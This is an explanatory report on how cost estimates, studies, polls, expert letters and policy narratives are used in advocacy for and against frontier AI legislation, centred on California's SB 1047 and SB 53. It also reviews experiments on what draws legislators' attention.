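# How evidence and narratives are used in advocacy for and against frontier AI legislation

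## What are frontier AI bills, and what counts as evidence or narrative?

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that puts duties on developers, the companies (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its aim is to reduce catastrophic risk, the risk that a model causes mass casualties or very large damage. In the United States, the fight over such bills began in earnest in 2024 with California's SB 1047. Since then, supporters and opponents have cited cost estimates, studies, polls and expert letters. They have also told stories in which reckless companies endanger the public or heavy-handed legislators drive innovation away.

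### What the bills require

Frontier AI bills draw on a short list of provisions. A developer may have to publish a safety framework (a document on how it tests its models for dangers and what it does when it finds them), report serious incidents to the state, allow independent audits, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. It may also face fines or liability. SB 1047 included nearly all of these provisions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University lists safety protocols, risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, with substantial fines for failure to comply and enforcement by the attorney general.

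A year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, California enacted a lighter bill, SB 53. The California Legislature's official analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists published safety frameworks and transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and protection for employees who report violations, but not audits.

Legislators usually decide who a bill covers by the computing power used in training, the cost of training or the company's revenue. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. SB 53 keeps the computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable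 and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to large frontier developers, as the government-relations firm MultiState notes in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Most start-ups fall outside these bills, so opponents who say that such a bill will hurt start-ups have to explain how. They usually answer that small firms build on models that large developers release.

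| Measure | Where | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | In force since 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 |
| SB 1047 | California | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | US Congress | The Senate struck it from a budget bill on 1 July 2025, by 99 votes to 1 |
| SB 53 | California | Law since 29 September 2025 |
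| RAISE Act | New York | Law since December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | California | Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026 |

Some entries in the table are not frontier AI bills in the strict sense. SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with auditors of AI systems, and the moratorium was an attempt at preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, are part of the same dispute.

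### Whom advocates can persuade, and when

In *Mastering the art of the narrative*, Jones and Crow (2018) advise storytellers to choose their venue and moment as carefully as the story itself. In a US state, those moments are the stages of a bill, which follow a fixed order. SB 53 went through them in less than nine months. It was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, and became law on 29 September (Plural Policy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

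In the first stage, drafting, the audience is one legislator, a few staff members and the outside groups that sponsor the bill. SB 53's sponsors on record were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Research can enter the bill's text directly at this stage. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, whose report emphasized transparency and reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then amended SB 53 along those lines, as MultiState describes.

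The bill then goes to a policy committee, a small group of legislators who specialise in the subject. They hear witnesses for and against the bill, and their staff write an analysis that sets out the arguments and names the organisations on each side. Expert testimony is most likely to influence the bill at this stage, because members can ask questions and still amend the bill in detail.

The appropriations committee has the narrower job of considering what the bill would cost the state. In California, the committee places bills above a modest cost on a "suspense file" and decides on them together, with little or no public testimony. An estimate of the staff an agency would need is therefore more directly relevant at this stage than an estimate of what companies would spend, although opponents bring up both.

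On the floor, the audience grows to include every member of the chamber, most of whom heard none of the testimony. Short messages, party leaders, constituents and polls count for more. The bill then goes through the same process in the other chamber, and the first chamber has to accept any changes. The Assembly last amended SB 53 on 5 September, a week before voting on it, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate agreed to the Assembly's version by 29 votes to 8.

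California's legislature can override a governor's veto with two thirds of each house, and 29 of 40 senators would have been enough in that chamber, but it hasn't overridden one in more than four decades. In practice the governor decides, so open letters and private lobbying focus on the governor's office in September. People drafting the next bill also draw on the reasons a governor gives. According to CSET, Newsom said he rejected SB 1047 because a law aimed at large, expensive models could create a false sense of security while smaller, dangerous ones went unregulated.

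### Kinds of evidence

Advocates in these fights rely on six kinds of evidence, which fail in different ways:

- Cost estimates put a money figure on compliance, on the state's own work or on the harm a law would prevent. They stand or fall with assumptions about how many firms the law covers and what those firms would have done anyway.
- Research includes academic studies and tests of what models can do. A test shows what a model did under laboratory conditions, from which advocates then argue about the world.
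- Expert judgement comes in letters, testimony and forecasts. Its weight depends on the expert's record and interests, and experts on AI risk disagree.
- Polls report what people say they want, which can shift with the wording of the question.
- Incidents are things that have happened. One incident proves that an event is possible and says little about how often to expect it.
- Personal testimony is a first-hand account by someone who suffered a harm, worked inside a company or runs a business that the law would affect.

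Researchers studying other policy debates have sorted evidence differently. *The Narrative Policy Framework* (Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, 2018) describes how one team sorted the evidence in gun policy messages into scientific studies, statistics, polls, legal arguments and "ipso dictum", a claim that rests only on the speaker's word. The last category is also useful for AI bills, because claims such as "this law will drive companies out of the state" are often made without a supporting study.

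How advocates use evidence is a separate question from how good the evidence is. In a dispute over a nuclear plant in India, the winning side cited science to show that the existing course was safe, while the losing side cited it to show how uncertain the policy they opposed was. Shanahan and colleagues consider general conclusions about evidence in policy narratives still tentative. The pattern may not carry over to AI, but it is a reason to ask why a speaker in a hearing is citing a particular study.

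### Policy narratives

The Narrative Policy Framework is a method in political science for coding stories about public problems and testing their effects. Michael Jones and Mark McBeth named it in 2010. *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework* (Jones, McBeth and Shanahan, 2022) describes four main elements of a policy narrative. The setting is the context that the narrator treats as relevant, such as laws, geography and economic conditions. The characters are typically victims who are or may be harmed, villains who cause the harm and heroes who promise to end it. The plot connects the characters to one another and to the setting. The moral is the point of the story, usually a policy solution or a call to act.

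This scheme treats evidence as part of a narrative's setting, so a story can include statistics. A narrative can also be true. Shanahan and colleagues state that the framework is used to record a story and try to measure its effect, not to judge whether it is true. A mother who accurately tells a committee how a chatbot harmed her child is telling a policy narrative if she asks for a law. So is an economist who presents a sound estimate as a story about small firms under threat.

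Jones and colleagues define a narrative as having at least one character and some reference to a policy. An interview on Nieman Storyboard sets a stricter definition that requires characters, plot, setting and a moral, which rules out a bare list or chronology. "Compliance would cost start-ups $10 million" meets the looser definition because it has a victim and refers to a policy. Without the word "start-ups", it has no character and meets neither definition. Because the choice of definition affects any count, a researcher who reports that most testimony on a bill is narrative has to say which one they used.

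Narrators also choose how many people to describe as affected. Political scientists expect a side that thinks it is losing to widen the conflict by saying that many people bear the costs and few get the benefits. They expect a side that thinks it is winning to do the opposite. Shanahan and colleagues report that in the fight over a wind farm off Cape Cod, the losing coalition told the widening kind of story 88 percent of the time and the winning coalition 46 percent. Experiments are needed to tell whether such stories change minds.

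Stories about particular bills draw on larger stories about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction, casts all of humanity as the potential victim and calls for strict international limits. The investor Marc Andreessen casts the people who build technology as heroes and regulators as obstacles. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on marginalised communities and puts present harms, such as those from biased systems, ahead of speculative futures. Because the comparison uses only one text for each outlook, it cannot show how common any of them is among lobbyists or legislators. But it shows that people who want AI regulated can disagree about who the victims are, which matters when a bill deals only with catastrophe.

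### Coalitions and the devil shift

Paul Sabatier set out the advocacy coalition framework in 1988, in *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change*, to explain how policy changes over a decade or more through the beliefs of competing groups. Members of a coalition in his sense must share a set of beliefs about policy and coordinate their activity over time, two conditions that Satoh, Gronow and Ylä-Anttila separate. Two companies that send similar letters against a bill meet the belief condition at most. The three sponsors of SB 53 come closer because they put their names to the same text, but one bill is little evidence of coordination over time.

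In *Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier and Christopher Weible (2007) divide beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs concern matters such as the proper reach of government and markets. Policy core beliefs apply these to a whole field, and include views on whether a state should regulate frontier models at all. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as a revenue threshold or a reporting deadline. Technical information can change secondary beliefs but rarely changes policy core beliefs, which tend to change after a shock such as a disaster, an economic slump or a change of government.

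If that is right, a good study is more likely to change a clause in a bill than to turn an opponent into a supporter. But the theory grew out of long-running disputes over energy and the environment between well-established camps. Frontier AI legislation is new, and some participants may not yet have fixed positions to defend, so evidence could count for more.

The idea of the devil shift also comes from the framework. *The Devil Shift* (Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin, 1987) defines it as the tendency to see opponents as stronger and more "evil" than they are, and tests parts of the argument with a survey of 200 people involved in land-use and water policy at Lake Tahoe. It cites an earlier study of US land agencies in which environmentalists and commercial users each believed that the other side had captured the officials. Sabatier later explained the shift by arguing that people filter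 new information through their existing beliefs and remember defeats better than victories. This strengthens bonds within a coalition and increases distrust between coalitions.

Narrative researchers use "devil shift" in a looser sense. They compare how often speakers cast opponents as villains with how often they cast themselves as heroes, and call it an "angel shift" when the hero claims are more common. This measure cannot detect exaggeration, because some opponents really are powerful or act in bad faith. To show a devil shift in the original sense, a researcher must measure the opponent's strength separately, for example with spending records. Some studies find the strategy more among losers, one found it among winners, and others found no link to winning or losing.

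### Two statements, coded

CSET paraphrases a short statement from each side of the debate over SB 1047. Most of the AI companies the bill would have covered, including OpenAI, worried that it would inhibit innovation, especially in the open-source community, because compliance would be nearly impossible once a developer had released a model publicly. After the veto, Wiener called it a setback for AI accountability and warned that it left powerful developers essentially regulating themselves, without binding rules.

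| Element | AI companies, against the bill | Senator Wiener, after the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | An open-source community that works with publicly released models | A state without binding rules for powerful AI |
| Villain | No person; the bill does the damage | Developers who answer only to themselves |
| Victim | Innovators, above all in open source | The public, by implication |
| Hero | None | None; lawmakers who would set rules, by implication |
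| Plot | The law asks for something developers cannot do after release, and innovation slows | A veto removes the check on developers, and accountability suffers |
| Moral | Reject the bill (implied) | Pass binding rules (implied) |

The companies blame a mistake, while Wiener comes closer to blaming people, so his statement leans towards the devil shift in the thinner sense. Neither statement cites a figure or a study, but both make claims that readers can check. Developers do lose control of copies once anyone can download a model, and readers can check the text of SB 1047 to see whether it demanded control over those copies. Whether Wiener's claim is true depends on how broadly one reads it. CSET counts 18 AI laws that California enacted in 2024, on topics from digital likenesses to education. None of them covers catastrophic risk, so he was right about the danger his bill addressed but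 would have been wrong about AI in general.

Another coder might well name Newsom as Wiener's villain, because the governor removed the check. Such disagreement is normal. In *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, Otmakhova and Frermann (2025) had four people code 100 US news articles on climate change and scored their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement was 0.81 for the victim, 0.76 for the hero and only 0.67 for the villain. Coders agreed on the storyline 37 percent of the time when they picked it whole from a list of 16, and 63 percent when the researchers derived it from separately coded elements.

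## Which messages get legislators' attention, and what do polls add?

To find out whether legislators read a message, researchers have to send messages to real offices, vary the content at random and record what the offices do. Classifying a message's content doesn't show whether any legislator read it. Two political scientists ran this kind of experiment on AI policy in late 2021, well before SB 1047, and others have run similar trials on subjects from veterans' benefits to childcare.

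### The email experiment on AI policy

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly sent out six versions of the email, which varied in content and framing. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, background on the think tank and a link to its website. The framing emphasized either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical effects. One story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the other was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021.

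Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. (Their summary for a London School of Economics blog gives 30 percent for stories.) The ethical frame did as well as the economic one in both parties. Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

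Both increases are relative to the control group, but the paper's abstract doesn't give the share of control offices that engaged or a margin of error. If 5 percent of control offices engaged, a 34 percent increase would raise that to 6.7 percent, or about one extra office for every 60 emails. If 20 percent engaged, the same increase would raise it to almost 27 percent, or about one extra office for every 15 emails.

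The difference between stories and expert information is probably noise. If about 2,400 offices received each kind of content and 5 percent of the control group engaged, stories drew in about seven more offices than expert information did, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 17. Schiff and Schiff are right to call the two equally effective, and the experiment does not prove that stories work better.

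The control also makes both kinds of content look effective, because it was an email about the organisation that sent it. It would be surprising if that had done better than an email with something to read about AI.

A click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. An aide may click on behalf of a member who never sees the email, and a member may click because she distrusts the sender. The emails invited people to a webinar rather than asking them to back a bill, and none of the six versions presented the opposing case. Schiff and Schiff call the stories "persuasive" in their summary, but they measured curiosity. Their result is most useful for the earliest stage of a bill, when an outside group is trying to get a legislator interested.

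### Stories and figures in other email trials

Messages on other subjects can divide the parties, even if a message on AI did not. In one trial, researchers emailed 6,509 state legislators about adverse childhood experiences. Some received national figures, some received figures for their own state, and some received state figures along with the cost to the state's public systems. According to *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (2022), the cost figures encouraged only Democrats to open the emails.

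It may also matter whose story it is. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use policy, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. In the first two, legislators clicked on the fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. Telling someone else's story did not help and sometimes reduced clicks. This seems to conflict with the AI experiment, in which a think tank told Robert Williams's story for him. The controls may explain the difference, because Penn State's control email already contained the fact sheet, so a story had to improve on the fact sheet alone.

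Winett studied how messages about public investment in childcare affected state legislators' attention and their support for the policy. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, narratives sometimes weakened that support, an effect that advocates would miss if they counted only clicks.

### Does the messenger matter?

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) measured whether legislators publicly supported real bills, an outcome closer to a vote. Its four experiments took place in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The researchers' partners were a citizen advocate, the in-house lobbyist of a private college and the president of a trade association for colleges. Only the first experiment also included a nonpartisan legislative staffer, and it did not compare the staffer with a professional lobbyist.

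In that first experiment, the advocate and the staffer met different legislators face to face and gave them the same information about bills on veterans' affairs. The advocate was a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well. The legislators each of them met, and the four of 16 bills they discussed, were chosen at random. In the other three experiments, the lobbyists sent research or economic forecasts in writing and asked legislators to tweet their support.

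| Experiment | Messenger | Measure of support | Control | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, March 2016 | Citizen advocate | Cosponsoring a veterans' bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 1, March 2016 | Legislative staffer | Cosponsoring a veterans' bill | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| 2, May 2016 | College lobbyist | Tweeting for an education budget item | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 3, January 2017 | College lobbyist | Tweeting for an education budget item | 3.4% | 2.4% |
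| 4, March 2018 | Trade association president | Tweeting for student aid | 0% | 0% |

Much of the staffer's ten-point lead was due to chance, because two bills that were already popular came up disproportionately often in the staffer's briefings. Once Camp and colleagues allowed for differences between bills, the staffer's effect fell to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The data therefore fit anything from a drop of about two points to a rise of about ten. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the staffer's information as influential.

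The case for the staffer rests partly on an experiment Zelizer ran in the same legislature a year earlier, in which briefings raised cosponsorship by about five points. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer says he worked for a caucus there and briefed about 75 legislators himself. Camp and colleagues say the same staffer took part in both experiments, so the successful messenger may have been one of the researchers. The result could still be correct, but a briefer with that skill and motivation is not typical of legislative aides.

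The results for lobbyists are weak evidence too. Hardly anyone tweeted, and the percentages in the second experiment amount to about six tweets in the control group and three in the other. In the second and third experiments, the control group was also asked to tweet, so the comparison tests only the effect of adding a one-page research report to a lobbyist's request. Camp and colleagues point out that they intervened when the content of the bills was largely settled, and that lobbyists may have more influence over drafting and amendments. They also cite an experiment in which lobbyists influenced legislative staff over dinner but not in the capitol building.

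A briefing paper that an interested party sends to every member late in the session would probably change few positions on a frontier AI bill. If neutral staff do have an advantage, an advocate with a good study should take it to the people who write the committee's analysis before sending it to the whole chamber.

### Does Congress follow the public?

Advocates also try to reach legislators indirectly, by getting the public to talk about an issue. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff, one of the two researchers behind the email experiment, looked for signs that this works on members of Congress. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 articles from the *New York Times*, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation, ethics, and competition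 with China. He then used time-series models, which allow for each group's past pattern, to test whether members of Congress tweeted more in weeks when the public did.

When public tweeting about AI as a whole rose by one standard deviation (a typical week-to-week swing), members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI than their usual 6.7 a week, an increase of 22 percent. Tweets by members of Congress had a much smaller effect on public tweeting, about 2 percent. For the innovation frame, the increase in Congress was 20 percent. The increases for the ethics frame (13 percent) and the competition frame (4 percent) were not statistically significant.

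Schiff concludes that the public has no special influence over how much Congress talks about ethics. But the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest effect, because members posted only about two tweets a week on ethics. People who tweet with #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, probably skewed toward enthusiasts and people who work in technology. Schiff warns against a causal reading, since a news event could prompt both groups to tweet in the same week. A second model tested whether one group's activity predicted the other's over the following two weeks. It gave similar results, which eases that concern somewhat.

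The share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Someone other than the tweeting public was presumably bringing the subject up. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal AI agenda, finds that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful in gaining attention, but that their concerns were added to a traditional innovation strategy rather than replacing it. All of this predates ChatGPT, and Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame has since become popular.

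### How AI bills become partisan

Legislators of both parties clicked on emails about ethics, but whether they vote together depends on what a bill says. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of laws on the use of AI passed between 2019 and 2022. They invited 7,355 legislators to take the survey, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators, so the results for Democrats rest on about 43 offices. Respondents were also probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

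Concern about social and ethical risks was almost as common among Republicans (70 percent) as among Democrats (76 percent), but the parties disagreed more about how to respond. Formal regulation was the preference of 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans. Most other Republicans wanted less formal government oversight, and 8 percent wanted the industry to regulate itself. Support for building up the government's own expertise in AI was also 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

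One case study covers a 2019 Idaho bill on algorithms that assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The bill would have required proof that such a tool was free of bias. In a hearing, opponents denied that there was racial bias to fix, or called it theoretical compared with the unfairness of cash bail. The bill's Republican sponsor then argued instead that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor, and that the state should at least be able to inspect it. The legislature dropped the bias requirement, kept public access to the tool's documents and data, and passed the bill unanimously.

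In Illinois, by contrast, bipartisan support weakened. A 2019 law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews had support from both parties. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, even though the amendment had no enforcement provisions and a Republican representative had defended it as a minimal burden.

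In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against it or asked for radical changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics testified. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition drew more Republican votes. Six academics testified, all in favour, and only two witnesses opposed it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics helped, and their survey offers some support, since legislators of both parties were equally willing to listen to academics on specific questions about AI. But the second bill restricted police and schools rather than insurers, which could explain the Republican votes on its own.

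Jacobson and colleagues call the underlying strategy "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach a new issue to whichever established policy area is politically friendliest and avoid areas where the parties already have fixed positions. By their account, a bill about an unfamiliar danger has a better chance of cross-party support than a bill about racial discrimination, and a duty to disclose has a better chance than a duty to prove safety. Frontier AI bills address an unfamiliar danger, and SB 53, which requires published frameworks and incident reports, is closer to a disclosure bill than SB 1047 was.

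Jacobson and colleagues examined only bills that became law, so their study doesn't show how many transparency bills failed. They also think the opportunity is shrinking as lobbying becomes better coordinated and the debate moves from general principles to enforceable rules.

### Polls as advocacy evidence

Camp and colleagues kept poll results out of their briefings because they wanted to test policy information alone, so their experiments cannot show whether a poll would have influenced anyone. Advocates clearly think polls influence legislators, since they keep paying for them. A poll can show a legislator that a vote is politically safe, which no technical study can do, though its weakness is that the sponsor chooses the question.

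The survey of legislators illustrates how much the choice of question matters, because the same people answered every question. About 96 percent supported the careful management of AI. Asked whether to start regulating now or wait, 65 percent said now. Only 45 percent said they would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. The other 55 percent were not necessarily opponents, but an advocate could accurately quote either "96 percent" or "less than half" from the same survey.

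The 73 percent of legislators who called social and ethical risks a major concern chose that statement over a single alternative, that the risks "will not be too difficult to address". That alternative is a strong claim to make about any new technology. The statement they chose calls only for innovators to take the risks more seriously, so a legislator could agree with it and still vote against every AI bill.

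The rival polls on SB 1047 came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, and the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. The bill was long enough that a pollster could describe it accurately in very different ways. Most people would probably support it if told that it required safety protocols and audits for models that might cause mass casualties. Support would probably fall if it were described as a new set of state rules with substantial fines. A question about fines on small start-ups would be misleading, because most start-ups fell outside the bill.

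The most reliable way to measure the effect of wording is to give each version to a random half of the same sample. Comparing polls from different sponsors, taken at different times with different questions, cannot separate the effect of wording from the effects of other differences between the polls.

Two newer polls concern independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems against safety criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites both as signs of public demand. In a 2025 poll by Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, 67 percent of respondents had a positive impression of these bodies, 70 percent called them "an important first step", and 56 percent would trust independent subject matter experts to develop safeguards for AI. In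 a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, nine in ten Americans supported guardrails for AI, and 86 percent favoured mandatory independent safety standards for developers, even if they slowed AI development.

Few of Fathom's respondents are likely to have had a view of verification organisations before the pollster described one, so they were reacting to the description. Words such as "independent" and "expert" supply much of the appeal in any description of this idea. People who want much stricter rules and people who want little more than a gesture can also both easily agree that something is "an important first step".

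The result also doesn't show which law the public wants. California's SB 813 sets up a system for designating verification organisations but does not require any developer to use one. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea. Supporters of all three could cite the same 70 percent. Surveys that compare options can help. Kalkar and colleagues describe one by Smith, McKenzie and Jones, whose respondents rated a combination of verification organisations and other mechanisms at least as highly as verification organisations alone.

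Quinnipiac's 86 percent is the stronger figure, because the question mentioned a drawback, slower AI development, and the pollster was not promoting a particular scheme. It is also higher than anything Fathom found, so a poll from a sponsor with an interest in the result does not always produce a higher figure. But many people would gladly accept slower AI development, and some would count it as a benefit. Opponents of frontier AI bills talk about lost jobs, companies leaving the state and China taking the lead. A poll that put those drawbacks to respondents would be a harder test, although it would have to avoid presenting them as certain.

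Kalkar and colleagues describe public demand as "growing", but these two polls cannot establish that because they used different questions and each was taken only once. Kalkar and colleagues also quote the percentages without the full questions, sample sizes or margins of error. Polls usually reach legislators this way, as a single number in a letter or a bill analysis, so a staff member who wants to know what the number means has to ask for the questionnaire.

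## How did the arguments over California's SB 1047 change between introduction and veto?

In the spring of 2024, critics of SB 1047 argued mainly that developers could not comply with the bill as Senator Scott Wiener had drafted it. By September the legislature had removed or softened many of the provisions they opposed, but the opposition had grown. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists twelve versions of the text, from its introduction on 7 February to its final form in late summer. Some of the best-known claims about the bill were true of one version but false of a later one, so checking a claim requires knowing which text was current when it was made.

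### February to May: an easy passage through the Senate

Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an offshoot of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk; Economic Security California Action; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Wiener presented the bill as pro-AI. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) opens with findings on the state's lead in AI research and the technology's promise for medicine, before turning to its dangers.

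The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, records the arguments at this stage. The bill then required a developer planning to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to first decide whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it could usually still train the model, but it needed extra safeguards, including a "kill switch", and had to test the model afterwards.

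Supporters relied mostly on expert judgement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, endorsed the bill, and Hinton asked for "legislation with real teeth". Committee staff also cited a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which both men had signed along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, the parent organisation of one of the bill's sponsors, had published that statement, which was one of the main pieces of evidence for the bill.

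Wiener added a technical argument that it was prudent to start testing at ten times the computing power used to train the largest models so far, which was probably about 10^25 operations. He reasoned that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used in training, and that testers had found no hazardous capabilities in the largest models but had seen "warning signs".

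A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) replied that the bill put developers in a "catch-22" because they had to certify a model's safety before training it, when they could not yet know what it was capable of. Committee staff answered that the bill only required developers to determine whether they could certify a model's safety, and let them proceed with safeguards if they couldn't. The coalition also complained about a clause that extended the bill to any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would have. Staff agreed that this definition was unclear, and Wiener promised to work on it.

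Some supporters wanted a tougher bill. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development the year before, asked for independent audits and a damage threshold below $500 million. But there was little sign of a public dispute. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) shows that the appropriations committee voted 7–0 on 6 May to send the bill to its suspense file, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May.

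### June: the Assembly committee rewrites the bill

By 5 June, Wiener had limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Without that minimum, the law would have covered smaller and smaller developers as computing got cheaper.

The next analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), was for a hearing on 18 June. It opens with a passage from "A Right to Warn", an open letter published earlier that month in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies asked the companies to be more open about risks and to let staff speak about them. Committee staff used the letter's phrase about losing control of autonomous AI systems to explain what SB 1047 would protect against. They also openly supported the bill, calling its requirements "not onerous" and "the bare minimum".

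Witnesses had little time for detail in oral testimony. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), records that the general rule that day was two witnesses per side, with two minutes each. The substantive arguments were in the written submissions, and the committee's amendments show which submissions had an effect.

CalChamber repeated its catch-22 objection, and this time the staff found it persuasive. They described the provision as confusing and removed the exemption for models that a developer had certified as safe in advance. The change CalChamber had prompted made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model now had to set up a safety programme and carry out risk assessments. The committee also made third-party audits compulsory from 2028 and replaced an instruction to "refrain from" releasing dangerous models with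 a plain prohibition, but it narrowed the shutdown requirement.

The committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) record that three members, all Republicans, did not vote. The bill passed 8 to 0, and then passed the Assembly's judiciary committee 9 to 1.

### July: the open letters

By July the dispute had spread well beyond the capitol, with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, campaigning against the bill. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quotes an a16z letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small businesses. The quoted passage is a prediction that rests on the firm's word, though a16z knows a good deal about what investors want.

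Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, also opposed the bill. Ng wanted lawmakers to target harmful uses of AI, such as non-consensual deepfake pornography. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with those uses. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, agreed with the aim of making developers accountable but objected that the bill seemed to have been written with large companies in mind, when public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train models.

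Each side also attacked the other's motives. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things", referring to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

Critics also warned of regulatory capture, meaning that the rules would protect the largest companies from competition. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which makes a deliberate plot unlikely. Rules can still favour large companies that never asked for them, but the critics would have had to show that the costs fell more heavily on smaller rivals.

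### August: the amendments and Anthropic's change of position

In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that such regulation was premature and that the industry should first agree on what a responsible policy looks like, as Goldman reports. In July the company moved to "support if amended", meaning that it would back the bill if its author made certain changes.

Wiener amended the bill substantially on 15 August. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, describes the main differences from the earlier drafts:

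- The planned Frontier Model Division, a new state agency, disappeared, and the attorney general, who already had the power to enforce the bill, took on oversight as well.
- The criminal penalty for perjury disappeared too.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harm, where earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance".
- The state had less power to act before any harm occurred.
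- A company that fine-tuned a covered model, which means training an existing model further, became responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million.

Some of the changes to the bill came from Anthropic's suggestions. In a letter after the August amendments, Amodei wrote that the new bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain and parts of it still seemed concerning or ambiguous. Kohler seems right to call this "measured support". Anthropic argued for acting soon because, it said, its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts pointed to serious misuse in perhaps one to three years.

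OpenAI opposed the amended bill, arguing that it would hamper innovation and that Congress should handle legislation on national security risks such as biological weapons. Committee staff had already quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the US Senate in 2023 that it was "vital" for companies to meet safety requirements, including external testing before release. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant only federal rules, but OpenAI's argument depended on Congress acting, and Congress had shown little sign of doing so.

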